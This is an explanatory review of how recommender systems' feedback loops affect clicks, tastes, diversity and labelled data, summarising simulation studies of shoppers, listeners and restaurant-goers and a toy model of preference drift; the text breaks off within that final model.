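# Feedback loops in recommender systems and their effects on preferences and human-labelled data

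## How a recommender learns from behaviour it has influenced

A recommender system is software that chooses or ranks items for a person by predicting how that person will respond to them. Online shops use recommenders to suggest products, streaming services to suggest songs and films, and social media platforms to order the posts in a feed. Most of these systems learn from what people click, play, buy or visit. They also influence those choices, because people are more likely to pick what a system shows them. Their training data therefore partly reflect the effects of their own earlier recommendations.

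In a feedback loop, a model's outputs influence the behaviour or labels that later train it. Researchers have linked such loops to individuals consuming a narrower range of items, demand concentrating on a few popular items, people growing more alike, and people's preferences changing. Evidence for one of these effects may have little bearing on another. A related loop occurs in human labelling when people correct a model's outputs and the corrections train the next version.

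### From clicks to a ranking

Some recommenders ask for opinions directly, through star ratings or thumbs up and down. Many people never rate anything, so most large systems rely on implicit feedback, meaning behaviour such as clicks, plays, purchases or visits that the system treats as evidence of preference. This evidence can be hard to interpret. In *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets* (2008), Hu, Koren and Volinsky, who had only viewing records from which to build a television recommender, pointed out that a television may be playing to a sleeping viewer and a purchase may be a gift. The records also contain no clear dislikes, because someone who never watched a programme may hate it or may never have heard of it.

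They solved this by turning each observation into two numbers, a preference and a confidence in that preference. Let *r* be the number of times a person watched a programme. The preference *p* is 1 if *r* is above zero, and 0 otherwise. The confidence is *c* = 1 + α*r*, where α is a constant they set to 40. One viewing gives a preference of 1 with confidence 41, and ten viewings raise the confidence to 401. A programme the person never watched gets a preference of 0 with a confidence of only 1, so the model treats not watching as very weak evidence of dislike.

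The next step is collaborative filtering, which predicts one person's preferences from the past behaviour of many people and needs no description of the items themselves. The term comes from the developers of Tapestry, an early recommender. In the version that Hu and colleagues built, the model holds a list of numbers for each person (*x*) and another for each programme (*y*), typically 20 to 200 numbers long. The predicted preference, *x*·*y*, is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two lists. Training adjusts the lists to minimise the sum of *c*(*p* − *x*·*y*)² over every pair of person and programme, plus a penalty on large values that keeps the model from fitting noise. An error on a high-confidence pair therefore adds far more to the sum than the same error on a programme nobody has tried. The algorithm holds the programme lists fixed while it solves for the people's lists,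 then does the reverse, and repeats this about ten times. The system then recommends to each person the *K* available programmes with the highest predictions.

Current systems use larger models for the same job. The code behind X's "For You" feed uses a transformer, the type of neural network that also underlies chatbots (X, 2026). It uses a user's history of likes, replies and shares to predict the probability of 15 possible responses to each candidate post. The post's score is a weighted sum of those probabilities. Blocking, muting and reporting have negative weights, so X collects some explicit dislikes. But a user who scrolls past a post is ambiguous in much the same way as the viewer who never watched.

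Momentary behaviour, such as a click or viewing time, is a practical signal for ranking because platforms can record it immediately for every item. A company may care more about revenue or user satisfaction, but it has no good way to trace either back to a single ranking decision, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* explains. The choice of signal can affect which content spreads. Until 2012 YouTube optimised for click-through rate, and clickbait thumbnails became common across the site. The company then switched to expected watch time.

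### Retraining and the closed loop

Because tastes shift and new items arrive, operators retrain their models on data that include users' responses to earlier recommendations. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) call the problem this creates algorithmic confounding in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*. Past recommendations and real preferences both produce clicks, and the log does not distinguish their effects.

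An invented example makes the mechanism visible. Someone likes two items, A and B, equally and clicks either one half the time it appears. The system shows each item once, and the person happens to click only A. The ranker counts clicks, so from then on it shows only A. After 20 more displays the log can be expected to look like this:

| | Item A | Item B |
|---|---|---|
| True chance of a click per display | 0.5 | 0.5 |
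| Displays | 21 | 1 |
| Expected clicks | 11 | 0 |
| Clicks per display | 0.52 | 0 |

The person's taste has not changed, but a count of 11 to 0 looks like a strong preference, and under the 2008 confidence formula the weight on "likes A" would have risen from 41 to 441. Ten of those eleven clicks contain no information about whether the person prefers A to B, because B was not on offer when they were made.

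Dividing clicks by displays gives an estimate of 0.52 for A, which is close to the truth, but the estimate for B is still zero. A ranker that always shows the item with the higher rate will therefore never show B again. The calculation requires a record of exposure, meaning what the system showed a person as distinct from what the person chose. This record shows that B's estimate is based on a single display, but only showing B again can correct the estimate.

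Now suppose everyone in a large population has these same tastes, and the ranker shows both items again whenever their counts are tied. Each round has an even chance of breaking the tie, so after five rounds only about 3% of people would still have a balanced log. The rest would be split about equally between apparent A-lovers and apparent B-lovers. Collaborative filtering might lead the system to show B again to some of the apparent A-lovers, if enough other people had clicked both items. But for half the population, the ranker would have settled on one item after the first round, with clicks recorded on that item only. Those records make A and B look like products for different audiences.

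Real systems are seldom this crude, because they show many items at once and mix in new ones, and people also search for things on their own. The loop can still distort a platform's tests. Developers commonly judge a new model by how well it predicts log data kept out of training. Chaney and colleagues point out that if an older recommender shaped that log, the test favours models that resemble the older one. In the example, a ranker that always puts A first would predict all 11 clicks, and one that alternated between A and B would score much worse, although the person would enjoy A and B equally.

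### Four things that can change

In the example, the recorded preference, which is the system's estimate of what a person likes, changed. Behaviour also changed, but only in that every later click went to A because the system offered nothing else. The preference itself did not change. Showing B again would test this. A person with unchanged taste would click B about half the time, whereas a person who now clicked it one time in five would probably have changed in some way, perhaps through habit or familiarity with A.

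Logs of ordinary use rarely allow such a check. Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which they infer from what people choose, from stated preferences, which they get by asking. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, observe that the options on offer limit what people can choose and that people do not always report their preferences accurately. A recommender's predictions can improve over time because the system has learned about its users, because the users have changed, or because the system has taught them to behave in ways that suit its objective, and the rise in accuracy looks the same in each case.

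Behaviour can change a lot while preferences stay the same. Chaney and colleagues assume fixed preferences for every user in their simulations. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) likewise distinguishes bias in a recommender's data, which can arise when preferences are static, from loops that change preferences. A change in preferences with little change in behaviour is harder to detect. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) note that a system could completely overwrite a user's preferences and still count as performing well, provided the user stayed engaged. Changes in preferences are not always harmful. Someone whose recommendations led them to love jazz may be glad of it, and Ashton and Franklin argue that one cannot tell a welcome shift from manipulation without knowing which preferences people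 want to have.

The fourth thing is the label, a judgement that someone attaches to a piece of data to train or test a model. A label is a deliberate answer to a question, such as whether a scan contains a tumour, whereas a click is a by-product of doing something else. Seeing a model's output before labelling can still move a person's answer closer to that output.

### Measuring variety and similarity

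Claims about narrowing can refer to one person's consumption or to a whole population's. Individual diversity is how varied one person's consumption is. Collective diversity is how evenly the population's consumption is spread over the available items. Homogenisation means that different people's choices become more similar.

For the first two, many studies use the Gini coefficient, which economists also use to measure income inequality. A score of 0 means every item has the same count, and higher scores mean more concentration, so diversity falls as the Gini rises. The Gini is the sum of the absolute differences between the counts in every ordered pair of items, divided by 2*d*² times the average count, where *d* is the number of items. A person who plays two songs four times each scores 0. If the counts are 7 and 1 instead, the differences add up to 12, the divisor is 2 × 4 × 4 = 32, and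 the score is 0.375.

The measure can miss concentration in one person's consumption. *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) calculates each individual's score using only the items that person has consumed at least once. Someone who plays one song eight times therefore scores 0, the same as someone who plays eight songs once each. The paper's collective version includes every item in the catalogue.

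The usual measure of similarity between two people is the Jaccard index, which is the number of items both have consumed divided by the number of different items that either has consumed. If one person has played songs A and B and another has played A and C, they share one song out of three, so the index is 1/3. It ranges from 0 for sets with no overlap to 1 for identical sets, and how often each person played a song does not affect it.

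These measures can move in different directions. For example, suppose four listeners each play a different artist eight times a month. Collective consumption is perfectly even, and no two listeners overlap. A recommender then suggests the first listener's artist to the other three, who split their plays equally between that artist and their old favourite. Three of the four listeners now hear twice as many artists as before. The totals for the four artists go from 8, 8, 8 and 8 to 20, 4, 4 and 4, which raises the collective Gini from 0 to 0.375. The average Jaccard index across the six pairs of listeners rises from 0 to about 0.42, while the individual Gini stays at 0 for everyone. Researchers call the combination of broader individual and narrower collective consumption the diversity paradox, and simulations give different results for how long the individual gain lasts.

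### From the "Daily Me" to feedback loops

The worry is older than most recommenders. Nicholas Negroponte, the founder of the MIT Media Lab, popularised the idea of a "Daily Me", a virtual newspaper tailored to one reader's tastes, and discussed it in the 1995 book *Being Digital*. Negroponte presented it as attractive, but others saw a danger in it, and in 2011 the internet activist Eli Pariser gave that danger its lasting name in *The Filter Bubble*. Pariser had asked friends to search Google for "Egypt" during that year's revolution, and the uprising appeared on one friend's first page of results but not on another's. The journalist Jacob Weisberg ran a similar test with five people of differing politics and found only minor differences, but both tests were too small to be conclusive.

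Here, a filter bubble means a narrowing of what a person sees that results from personalisation. People often use "echo chamber", a term the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised in 2001, to mean the same thing. Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues reviewed 144 articles for *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (2024). They used "filter bubble" for an individual whose content comes to match their own beliefs or preferences, and "echo chamber" for a group whose members reinforce one another's opinions or choices. By these definitions, a solitary viewer whose feed has shrunk to cycling videos is in a filter bubble but not an echo chamber, and a forum can be an echo chamber even if it has no recommender.

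The evidence for echo chambers and filter bubbles is disputed. A 2022 literature review from the Reuters Institute at Oxford, *Echo chambers, filter bubbles, and polarisation*, found that echo chambers are much rarer than people assume, and found no support for the filter bubble hypothesis. How widely these findings apply depends on how the terms are defined. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *From "Filter Bubbles", "Echo Chambers", and "Rabbit Holes" to "Feedback Loops"*, collected a range of incompatible definitions, so a platform could meet one but not another. Pariser used "filter bubble" to mean a unique universe of information for each person, while some later researchers meant a fall in the diversity of someone's recommendations over time. Others measured the share of a person's news visits that went to sites of the opposite political slant.

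Stray and colleagues prefer to study three variables: what people engage with, what the system shows them and what they think. Engagement can influence what the system shows, which can influence what people think, which in turn influences what they engage with. This breaks a vague question into three that experiments can answer. It also allows for limits on these effects, since people have finite time and hear from friends and family too. It divides responsibility as well, because the platform's algorithm controls only how engagement affects what people are shown. Stray and colleagues think all three effects probably exist but are often small and depend on context. They knew of no study that had measured the whole loop consistently on a real recommender.

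They also hold that the phenomenon is of interest only if people's opinions change. That seems too strict. In the A and B example, what the recommender displays affects what people click, and those clicks affect what it displays next. The maker of item B loses an audience even if nobody's opinion changes.

In *Human-AI Coevolution*, Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues (2023) give a broader account, using the title term for the continuous influence of people and AI algorithms on each other. Librarians, friends and advertisers have always steered choices, but they argue that AI recommenders make the steering more pervasive and persuasive, leave a more complete trace of it in data, adapt faster and make the whole system more complex. In one of their examples, from 2017, navigation apps sent drivers off congested highways and through the small town of Leonia, New Jersey, until residents could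 not get out of their driveways. Such route choices alter travel times, which determine the next recommendations. They also describe a simulation of predictive policing in which officers go where the model expects crime and record the crimes they find there. Those records draw more officers to the same districts, just as clicks on displayed items lead the click-counting ranker to display them more.

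Pedreschi and colleagues are inconsistent about which of two of the four changes they are describing. They write in the abstract that trained models shape people's later preferences, but in the body of the article that the models influence later choices, which is a weaker claim and much easier to support. The stronger claim is hard to test, they explain, because the available data typically record what users chose without the recommendations that came before, and outsiders do not know how often platforms retrain their models. A proper study would track the recommendations, the responses and the retraining through every cycle of the loop. Few researchers outside the companies can get such data, and many use simulations instead.

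## Simulated shoppers, listeners and diners under repeated retraining

Researchers who simulate a recommender can see everything that a platform keeps private. They decide what each simulated person likes, log every recommendation and choice, retrain the model on a fixed schedule, and run the same period again with one setting changed. But they also have to invent rules for how people choose, with and without a recommender, so a result can come from those rules as easily as from the feedback loop.

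### Fixed tastes and converging behaviour

In the best-known early simulation, by Chaney and colleagues, communities of 100 users with unchanging tastes chose from a growing catalogue. Each user had 20 numbers describing general preferences, and each item had 20 matching attributes. Together these determined the item's utility, meaning how much that user would get out of it. On average, users knew 98% of an item's utility in advance. At every step, ten new items arrived and each user picked the untried item with the highest product of known utility and *n*^(−0.8), where *n* is the item's place in the recommended list. A user would therefore choose the tenth item over the first only if its known utility was more than six times as high.

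Of the four recommenders, one ranked items by overall popularity, one matched item attributes to each user, one relied on the choices of a user's friends, and one used matrix factorisation, the two-list method behind Hu, Koren and Volinsky's television recommender. Chaney and colleagues compared them with an "ideal" recommender that ranked items by each user's true utility. To measure homogenisation, they paired each user with the most similar other user, according to the recommender's representation of them. They then calculated the Jaccard index of the pair's choices and subtracted the same pair's index under the ideal recommender. A positive result means the two users behaved more alike than their tastes justified.

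In one version, the recommenders trained only once, after 50 of the 100 steps. Paired users became slightly more alike and then returned to the ideal level. In the other, the recommenders trained at every step after the first ten. All four then made users more alike than the ideal did, and this extra similarity kept growing without a matching gain in utility.

The two versions also differed in ways besides the number of trainings. The repeated version gave users 90 steps of recommendations, compared with 50 in the single version. The single version could recommend only items that existed when it trained, and because users never chose the same item twice, its stock of good suggestions must have shrunk during the run. These differences may explain some of the gap between the versions.

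Chaney and colleagues also claim in their title that the loop decreases utility, but in their abstract they claim only that behaviour became more alike without an increase in utility. They found that individual users who got less utility generally overlapped more with their nearest neighbour. This correlation could arise if the model represents people with unusual tastes badly and keeps offering them what the majority likes.

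In *T-RECS*, a paper presenting a general simulation tool, Lucherini, Sun and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the experiment from its published description without asking for the original code. They ran each recommender 400 times, compared with ten in the original. Homogenisation was again much greater with repeated training, and random recommendations again stayed close to the ideal. The curves did not match exactly. For example, after a single training, some models kept homogenising users at a slower rate, whereas in the original the effect had faded. The replication makes it unlikely that a programming error produced the main finding. But it used the same rules for how users choose, so it cannot show that real people choose that way.

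Other simulations start from real data. In *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020) began with a million film ratings by 6,040 MovieLens users. In each of 20 rounds, they trained a recommender and gave every user a list of films. They then simulated each user's choice from the list, with probabilities that depended only on a film's rank, and added the chosen film to the user's profile with an estimated rating. The average popularity of the recommended films rose under all three algorithms tested.

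They explain this with simple arithmetic. If the log holds *D* records and recommended films are on average θ more popular than the films in the log, adding *K* accepted recommendations raises the log's average popularity by *K*θ/(*D* + *K*). For example, adding 100 records averaging 120 viewers per film to 1,000 records averaging 100 would raise the average to 101.8. The next model trains on that log, so its recommendations start from a higher level. The argument works only while recommended films remain more popular than those in the log, which Mansoury and colleagues assume for every round.

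The mix of genres in users' profiles also moved steadily away from its starting point. It moved further for women than for men, and the two groups' profiles grew more alike. Men had supplied three quarters of the ratings, so the films added to women's profiles were more likely to be ones that men had rated. Mansoury and colleagues point out that this is a change in how the system represents taste, not in users' intrinsic preferences. Their simulation could not have shown a change in preferences, because the simulated viewers chose by rank alone and had no tastes to change.

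### Two years of shopping and listening

Chaney and colleagues had no real consumption data, and Mansoury and colleagues had ratings, which people usually give once per film. Barlacchi and colleagues wanted to study repeated behaviour, so in February 2026 they used purchase histories volunteered by American Amazon customers and listening logs from the music site Last.fm. After dropping people with patchy records, they had 1,021 shoppers and 1,448 items from Amazon, and 366 listeners and 9,254 artists from Last.fm. The Amazon "items" appear to be product categories, such as coffee and electrical outlets, because the original data contain 939,082 products in 1,871 categories. If so, buying a second brand of coffee would count as a repeat purchase.

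The simulation runs as follows:

1. The first six months of real data train and test the recommender.
2. On each simulated day, the people who were active on that day in the real data choose as many items as they really did.
3. For each choice, the adoption rate gives the probability that the person takes something from a list of 20 recommendations. Items with higher scores are more likely picks.
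4. Otherwise the person chooses unaided.
5. At the end of the month the recommender retrains on the choices so far, and the cycle repeats for 24 months. After the first year it uses only the latest 12 months plus the initial data.

Barlacchi and colleagues ran the simulation with eight recommenders at adoption rates of 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1, five times each. The simplest recommender, ItemKNN, suggests items that often appear in the same histories as items a person already has. Most of the others are neural networks or models that use the network of links between people and items. One of these, SpectralCF, produced the most extreme results.

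The rule for unaided choice matters as much as the recommenders. Each person chooses from a set of candidates, of which 40% are currently popular with everyone, 40% are the person's own most frequent items and 20% are random items new to that person. The chance of picking a candidate is proportional to e^(*V*/τ), where τ controls how evenly the choices spread and

*V* = *c* + *G* log(1 + *s*) + λ/(1 + *s*) + random noise.

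Here *s* is the total number of times people have consumed the item, *G* is the person's own Gini coefficient, λ sets the size of a bonus for rare items, and *c* is the person's average number of interactions. Because *c* is the same for every candidate, it cancels out when the values of *V* become probabilities. The rest of the formula has no term for how much the person likes the item, so individual taste enters only through the candidates from the person's own history.

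An unaided shopper in this model therefore has feedback loops too. Popular items become candidates for everybody, which helps them stay popular, and buying an item often keeps it among a person's own candidates. Barlacchi and colleagues describe the rule as a structured null model, more realistic than pure popularity and less arbitrary than random choice. That is a reasonable aim, but the rule means that their "no recommender" results already include feedback loops.

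On Amazon, demand generally became more concentrated as shoppers relied more on recommendations. With SpectralCF, the collective Gini after 24 months was 0.71 at zero adoption and 0.95 at full adoption. The average overlap between shoppers more than doubled for SpectralCF, BPR and DCN-V2. When adoption under SpectralCF rose from 0.2 to 0.8, coffee purchases rose 36% and electrical outlet purchases fell 86%.

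The effects on Last.fm were much milder. The collective Gini changed little with adoption. Overlap between listeners rose by at most 15%, and with ItemKNN it fell slightly. The most popular music gained plays, but mainly from people who already listened to it.

Barlacchi and colleagues attribute the contrast partly to the sparser Last.fm data, in which listeners have little in common because the catalogue is large. Their accuracy tests suggest that differences in how much of the catalogue each model recommends may also contribute. Before the simulation began, SpectralCF's recommendations to all Amazon shoppers combined covered only 1.7% of the items, or about 25. DCN-V2 covered 4% and BPR 7%, while the other five models covered between 39% and 71%. The three narrowest models also had the sharpest rises in the collective Gini. On Last.fm, SpectralCF covered 57% of the catalogue and concentrated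 listening far less.

Shoppers who rely entirely on lists drawn from some 25 items will concentrate on those items in the first month, whether or not the model ever retrains. The researchers report no version in which the recommender trained once and then stayed fixed, which they would have needed to separate the effect of retraining from the effect of the short lists. The rise from 0.71 to 0.95 measures the effect of following SpectralCF for two years, and how much of it comes from retraining is unknown.

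### The diversity paradox

In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, published four months earlier, the same group (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) ran a similar model on a larger sample of Amazon shoppers and got a result that fits the diversity paradox. Compared with no adoption, full adoption lowered the average individual Gini by 11% to 35%, depending on the recommender, while most recommenders raised the collective Gini, by up to 28%. The individual Gini fell among medium and heavy buyers but hardly changed among those who bought least.

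Overlap between shoppers rose by 110% under a model called LightGCN and fell by 33% under NeuMF, the most accurate of the group. SpectralCF had only a moderate effect on overlap in this simulation, although it was among the strongest homogenisers a few months later. These effects seem specific to a particular model fitted to a particular sample, so they are hard to predict from the algorithm alone.

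Mauro, Minici and Pappalardo (2026), in *The urban impact of AI*, found the same paradox in visits to city venues and showed how its two effects can occur together. They simulated 1,083 users of the check-in app Foursquare in New York and found similar results when they repeated the analysis for Tokyo. Without recommendations, the simulated users either returned to a familiar venue or explored a new one, and they explored less often as they came to know more venues. Under full adoption of the neural recommender MultiVAE, the individual Gini fell from about 0.2 to 0.09, while the collective Gini rose by about 47%, to 0.7.

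People in the simulation visited new places, but largely the same ones as each other. The most popular tenth of venues accounted for 33% of all person-venue pairings in the real data and 57% of the new pairings in the simulation. ItemKNN was again the exception, slightly reducing the collective Gini under full adoption.

In their February 2026 paper, Barlacchi and colleagues argue that the individual half of the paradox is "illusory". Earlier work, including their own, had compared the end states of simulations with different adoption rates. When they followed each simulation month by month, the individual Gini rose throughout, on both datasets and at all adoption rates. They conclude that the feedback loop progressively narrows what each person consumes, and that a higher adoption rate only makes each person's consumption more diverse at the start.

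The tested adoption rates include zero, which undermines the conclusion. At zero adoption, the recommender still retrains every month, but nobody follows its suggestions, so there is no feedback loop between recommendations and choices. If individual diversity falls along a similar path in that case too, something other than the recommender must be lowering it.

The end-state comparison that Barlacchi and colleagues criticise is the comparison with a control group, which shows how two years of following recommendations differ from two years of choosing unaided. By that test, recommendations increased individual diversity in the Last.fm simulation, where the final individual Gini was sharply lower at high adoption for every recommender. On Amazon the difference was small, and with some models diversity dipped slightly at intermediate adoption rates. The group's 2025 paper also cites some support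 from outside simulation, a randomised experiment by Dokyun Lee and Kartik Hosanagar on a real retail site, in which collaborative filtering increased individual diversity and reduced collective diversity.

One likely reason individual diversity falls without a recommender is that the rule for unaided choice keeps offering people their own most frequent items. Another is that the individual Gini ignores untried items, so trying something new can make a person look less diverse. Suppose someone has bought two items four times each, which gives a score of 0, and then tries a third item once. The counts become 4, 4 and 1. The differences add up to 12, the divisor is 2 × 9 × 3 = 54, and the score rises to 0.22.

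The same thing can happen month after month to a person whose habits never change. Imagine a shopper who buys coffee four times a month and also tries one new item each month:

| Months of history | Distinct items bought | Individual Gini |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.55 |
| 24 | 25 | 0.76 |

Measured by the Gini coefficient, this shopper's diversity has collapsed, even though the history has grown from 2 different items to 25. Barlacchi and colleagues define the score over a person's consumption history, which lengthens as the simulation runs, so longer histories could account for at least part of the rise they report.

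The score can also be misleading in the opposite direction. When Last.fm listeners followed SpectralCF, their individual Gini fell because they spread their plays more evenly over artists they already knew, and Barlacchi and colleagues warn against reading this as exploration. An appendix charts how many items each person covered, which could help separate these cases, but the argument against the paradox is based on the Gini.

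The evidence is stronger for the collective half of the paradox. In the Amazon simulations, the collective Gini followed a different path at each adoption rate, rising faster at first when the rate was higher, so a trend common to all the simulations cannot explain the increase. The Gini then levelled off, which suggests that concentration approaches a limit.

Agreement among these three papers is weaker evidence than agreement among independent studies, because Luca Pappalardo is an author of all three and their models share a design. Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach, a different group, tested nine algorithms in *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems*. They ran each for 50 rounds on four datasets covering films, music and product reviews. In each round, every user picked one item at random from a list of 30 and the models retrained. Collective diversity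 fell over time under almost every algorithm. A neural model on the smallest dataset was a consistent exception, and under another algorithm demand spread more widely at first and then narrowed.

The simulated users in this study always chose from the recommendations, so there is no group that chose without them. The results can still be compared with a calculated baseline. On the review site Epinions, recommending items at random would have added about one rating per item in each round. The average popularity of the recommended items rose much faster than that.

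### Restaurants with limited seats

Unlike a streamed song, a restaurant can serve only a limited number of people at once. Diners also have to be close enough to get there, and each one changes who the others eat among. In *Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation*, Weng, Chen and colleagues (2026), including Mauro and Pappalardo, built all three facts into a simulation of Boston, San Francisco, Detroit and Chicago. They also ran a second version of every algorithm that trained only once, a control missing from the Amazon and Last.fm simulations.

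Weng and colleagues used six months of phone location data from 2016 and 2017 to simulate 4,000 residents in each area, or 8,000 in Chicago, with equal numbers from neighbourhoods in each quarter of the local income distribution. Residents kept their real schedules, repeated to cover about three years, and the simulation changed only where they ate. For each trip, the recommender offered the 20 highest-ranked venues that were within a realistic distance and still had room. For example, a venue with ten real visits in a given week could take 15 in the matching simulated week. In the main setting, the adoption rate was 1, so every food trip followed the recommendations, and the recommender retrained each week on the previous four months of visits.

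The results for Boston show how much the algorithms differ. Accuracy is a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when the places people actually visited appear nearer the top of the list. "Unvisited" is the share of venues that no simulated resident had visited in the past three months.

| Algorithm | Ranks venues by | Accuracy | Unvisited, trained once | Unvisited, retrained weekly | Income segregation |
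|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UR-POI | the resident's own past visits | 0.322 | 15.1% | 45.8% | 0.353 |
| ItemKNN | similarity to venues the resident has visited | 0.308 | 5.1% | 21.0% | 0.283 |
| UserKNN | visits by similar residents | 0.271 | 19.3% | 61.8% | 0.225 |
| Markov | where everyone goes next from a similar place | 0.066 | 12.0% | 47.1% | 0.182 |

Across the four areas, between 21% and 71% of venues went unvisited with weekly retraining, against 5% to 30% with a single training. To estimate the share of unvisited venues due to retraining, Weng and colleagues divided the difference between the two percentages by the percentage with weekly retraining. For UR-POI in Boston this gives (45.8 − 15.1)/45.8, or 67%. Over all areas and algorithms the share ranged from 55% to 75%. Since the two versions were otherwise identical, this is the clearest evidence in any of these simulations that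 retraining itself has an effect.

If nobody visits a restaurant for four months, it drops out of the training data and the recommender stops suggesting it. With an adoption rate of 1, nobody visits without a recommendation, so the restaurant can't re-enter the data. A recommender that chose at random under the same distance and capacity limits left only 3% of Boston's venues unvisited, so those limits don't explain the loss.

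The size of the loss depends heavily on that adoption rate. When Weng and colleagues lowered it to between 0.25 and 0.75 in Boston, fewer venues went unvisited under every algorithm. They call a venue's loss of visits "venue disappearance", but an unvisited venue has lost only the simulated residents. The location data include at least 65,000 other people in each area, whose real visits continue unchanged. Total capacity was also only moderately larger than total demand, so most of the venues that emptied must have had few visits to begin with. The claim in the abstract that at least a fifth of venues stop receiving visits "under every algorithm" holds for the four algorithms in the table but not for LightGCN, which the researchers tested only in Boston and which left 17.8% unvisited.

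Losses were heaviest in neighbourhoods that already had little activity. An increase of one standard deviation in an area's visit density was associated with 48% lower odds that a venue there would go unvisited. Poorer neighbourhoods also lost somewhat more venues than richer ones with similar activity, but this association was much weaker.

The last column of the table measures how unevenly the people around someone at restaurants are spread over the four income groups. Weng and colleagues take each group's share of those people, add up the absolute differences from 25%, and multiply by two thirds. The result is 0 for an even mix and 1 for someone who meets only one group. If 40% of the people around you come from one group and 20% from each of the others, your score is 0.2. Income here means the median income of a person's home neighbourhood, because the data contain no personal incomes.

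Boston residents' real visits had an average income segregation score of 0.291. UR-POI raised segregation by 21% in Boston and by at least 15% in the other areas, because it kept sending people back to places they already knew. Retraining accounted for about three quarters of the increase. The score of the lowest-income group, already the most segregated in Boston, rose from 0.360 to 0.413. UserKNN and Markov instead increased mixing between income groups.

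The four algorithms rank in the same order by accuracy and by segregation in every area, so a company that chose the most accurate one would also choose the most segregating. Four algorithms are too few to establish a general rule, and these four also differ in how much they rely on a person's own history. People tend to return to familiar places, so an algorithm that uses this habit will predict well and will also reproduce the mix of people they meet there.

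UserKNN and Markov mixed residents by homogenising their visits. They sent people to the same restaurants, and the overlap between residents' visits was 4.4 to 6.2 times its real level. Chaney and colleagues considered homogenisation beyond the ideal level harmful because it brought users no extra utility. In a city, it can bring rich and poor together, but it can also draw customers away from other restaurants. UserKNN left the most venues unvisited in all four areas.

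In an earlier study, Mauro and colleagues also found that UserKNN sharply increased inequality in visits between venues and ItemKNN did not. Their results on retraining are less informative. Switching from weekly to daily retraining made little difference, but they did not test a version that trained only once. They also used check-ins, which people post voluntarily, and set no limit on how many people a venue could hold. The two studies differ in their findings on individuals. Every recommender that Mauro and colleagues tested spread each person's visits more evenly, but they tested nothing like UR-POI, which can only rank places a person has already been.

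### Moving quiet restaurants up the list

Weng and colleagues also tested a remedy that leaves the original algorithm in place and reorders its output. They call it tail-boost. Each venue gets a bonus that is larger when fewer residents have visited it in the past four months. Both the bonus and the algorithm's own score run from 0 to 1, and the new score is

(1 − λ) × original score + λ × bonus,

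where λ sets the strength of the intervention. With λ at 0.5, a busy favourite with an original score of 1 and no bonus ends up at 0.5. A quieter place with a score of 0.3 and a bonus of 0.8 reaches 0.55 and overtakes it.

For each algorithm in Boston, the researchers chose the strongest setting that reduced its accuracy by no more than 15%. With these settings, the share of unvisited venues fell by 54% to 75%. Segregation fell by 4% to 14% under three of the algorithms and rose by 1% under Markov. Under UR-POI, residents were still 13% more segregated than in their real visits. These figures come from one simulation per algorithm, although repeated runs at other strengths also showed large reductions in unvisited venues.

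People often avoid restaurants where their own income group is a small minority, so Weng and colleagues checked whether tail-boost sent them to such places. They measured the share of each person's venues where that person's income group made up at least half of the visitors. This share fell only under ItemKNN, by about 8%.

A more personalised method, called xQuAD, was far less effective. It adjusts each person's list to include less popular venues in proportion to their share of that person's past visits. In Boston, its effect on unvisited venues ranged from a 9% reduction to a 1% increase. Most people's histories contain few unpopular venues, so lists that match those histories also contain few.

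Holzleitner and colleagues had more success with xQuAD. On film data, xQuAD and a second method, which matches the popularity of recommendations to each person's history, both limited the dominance of popular items for all 50 rounds. The methods had a noticeable effect only at weights of 0.6 or 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the sparse Epinions data, they sometimes had little effect even at those weights.

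All these methods would score worse on standard accuracy tests, which measure how well recommendations match past behaviour and don't count any benefit that builds up over later rounds. But both simulations leave out a risk that would worry a platform, which is that people may ignore recommendations they dislike. The simulated diners in Boston follow the recommendations on every trip, and the simulated film viewers pick from their list in every round, however poor the suggestions become. If real diners ignored the recommendations, quiet restaurants would gain no customers from them.

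## Mathematical models of interests that drift toward what is shown

In the simulations of shoppers, listeners and diners, people's choices changed but their tastes were fixed. Other researchers let tastes change too. They write down a rule for how a recommendation changes someone's interest, then work out what happens when the rule is applied thousands of times. The results follow mathematically from the rule, but testing whether the rule is right requires data on people.

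### One person and two items

As an invented example, let *p* be a person's interest in item A and 1 − *p* their interest in item B. Each time an item is shown, the person's interest in it rises by 5% of its remaining distance to 1. Showing A therefore changes *p* to 0.95*p* + 0.05, and showing B changes it to 0.95*p*.

If the system always shows A, each display multiplies the distance between *p* and 1 by 0.95, so after *n* displays the distance is 0.95^*n* times its starting value. For someone who starts at *p* = 0.50, 20 displays reduce the distance to 0.50 × 0.358, or about 0.18, which raises *p* to about 0.82.

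Now suppose the system matches its displays to the person's current interests, showing A with probability *p*. The average value of *p* after the next display is

*p*(0.95*p* + 0.05) + (1 − *p*)(0.95*p*) = *p*.

Gains and losses cancel, so the average of *p* over many people stays the same even though each person's *p* changes. A display raises *p* by 0.05(1 − *p*) with probability *p*, or lowers it by 0.05*p* with probability 1 − *p*. This leaves the average of *p* unchanged but adds 0.0025 times the average of *p*(1 − *p*) to the average of *p*². Since *p*(1 − *p*) equals *p* − *p*², each display multiplies the average of *p*(1 − *p*) by 0.9975, and that average shrinks toward zero. Because *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.25 for someone with equal interests and 0 for someone interested in only one item, people's interests drift toward a single item.

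After 2,000 displays, the average of *p*(1 − *p*) has fallen from 0.25 to about 0.0017. Anyone whose *p* is still between 0.05 and 0.95 has a *p*(1 − *p*) of at least 0.0475, so at most 3.5% of people can remain in that range. The average *p* is still 0.50, so the others have split about equally between A and B. Someone whose *p* has reached 0.99 has at most a 2% chance of ever returning to 0.50.

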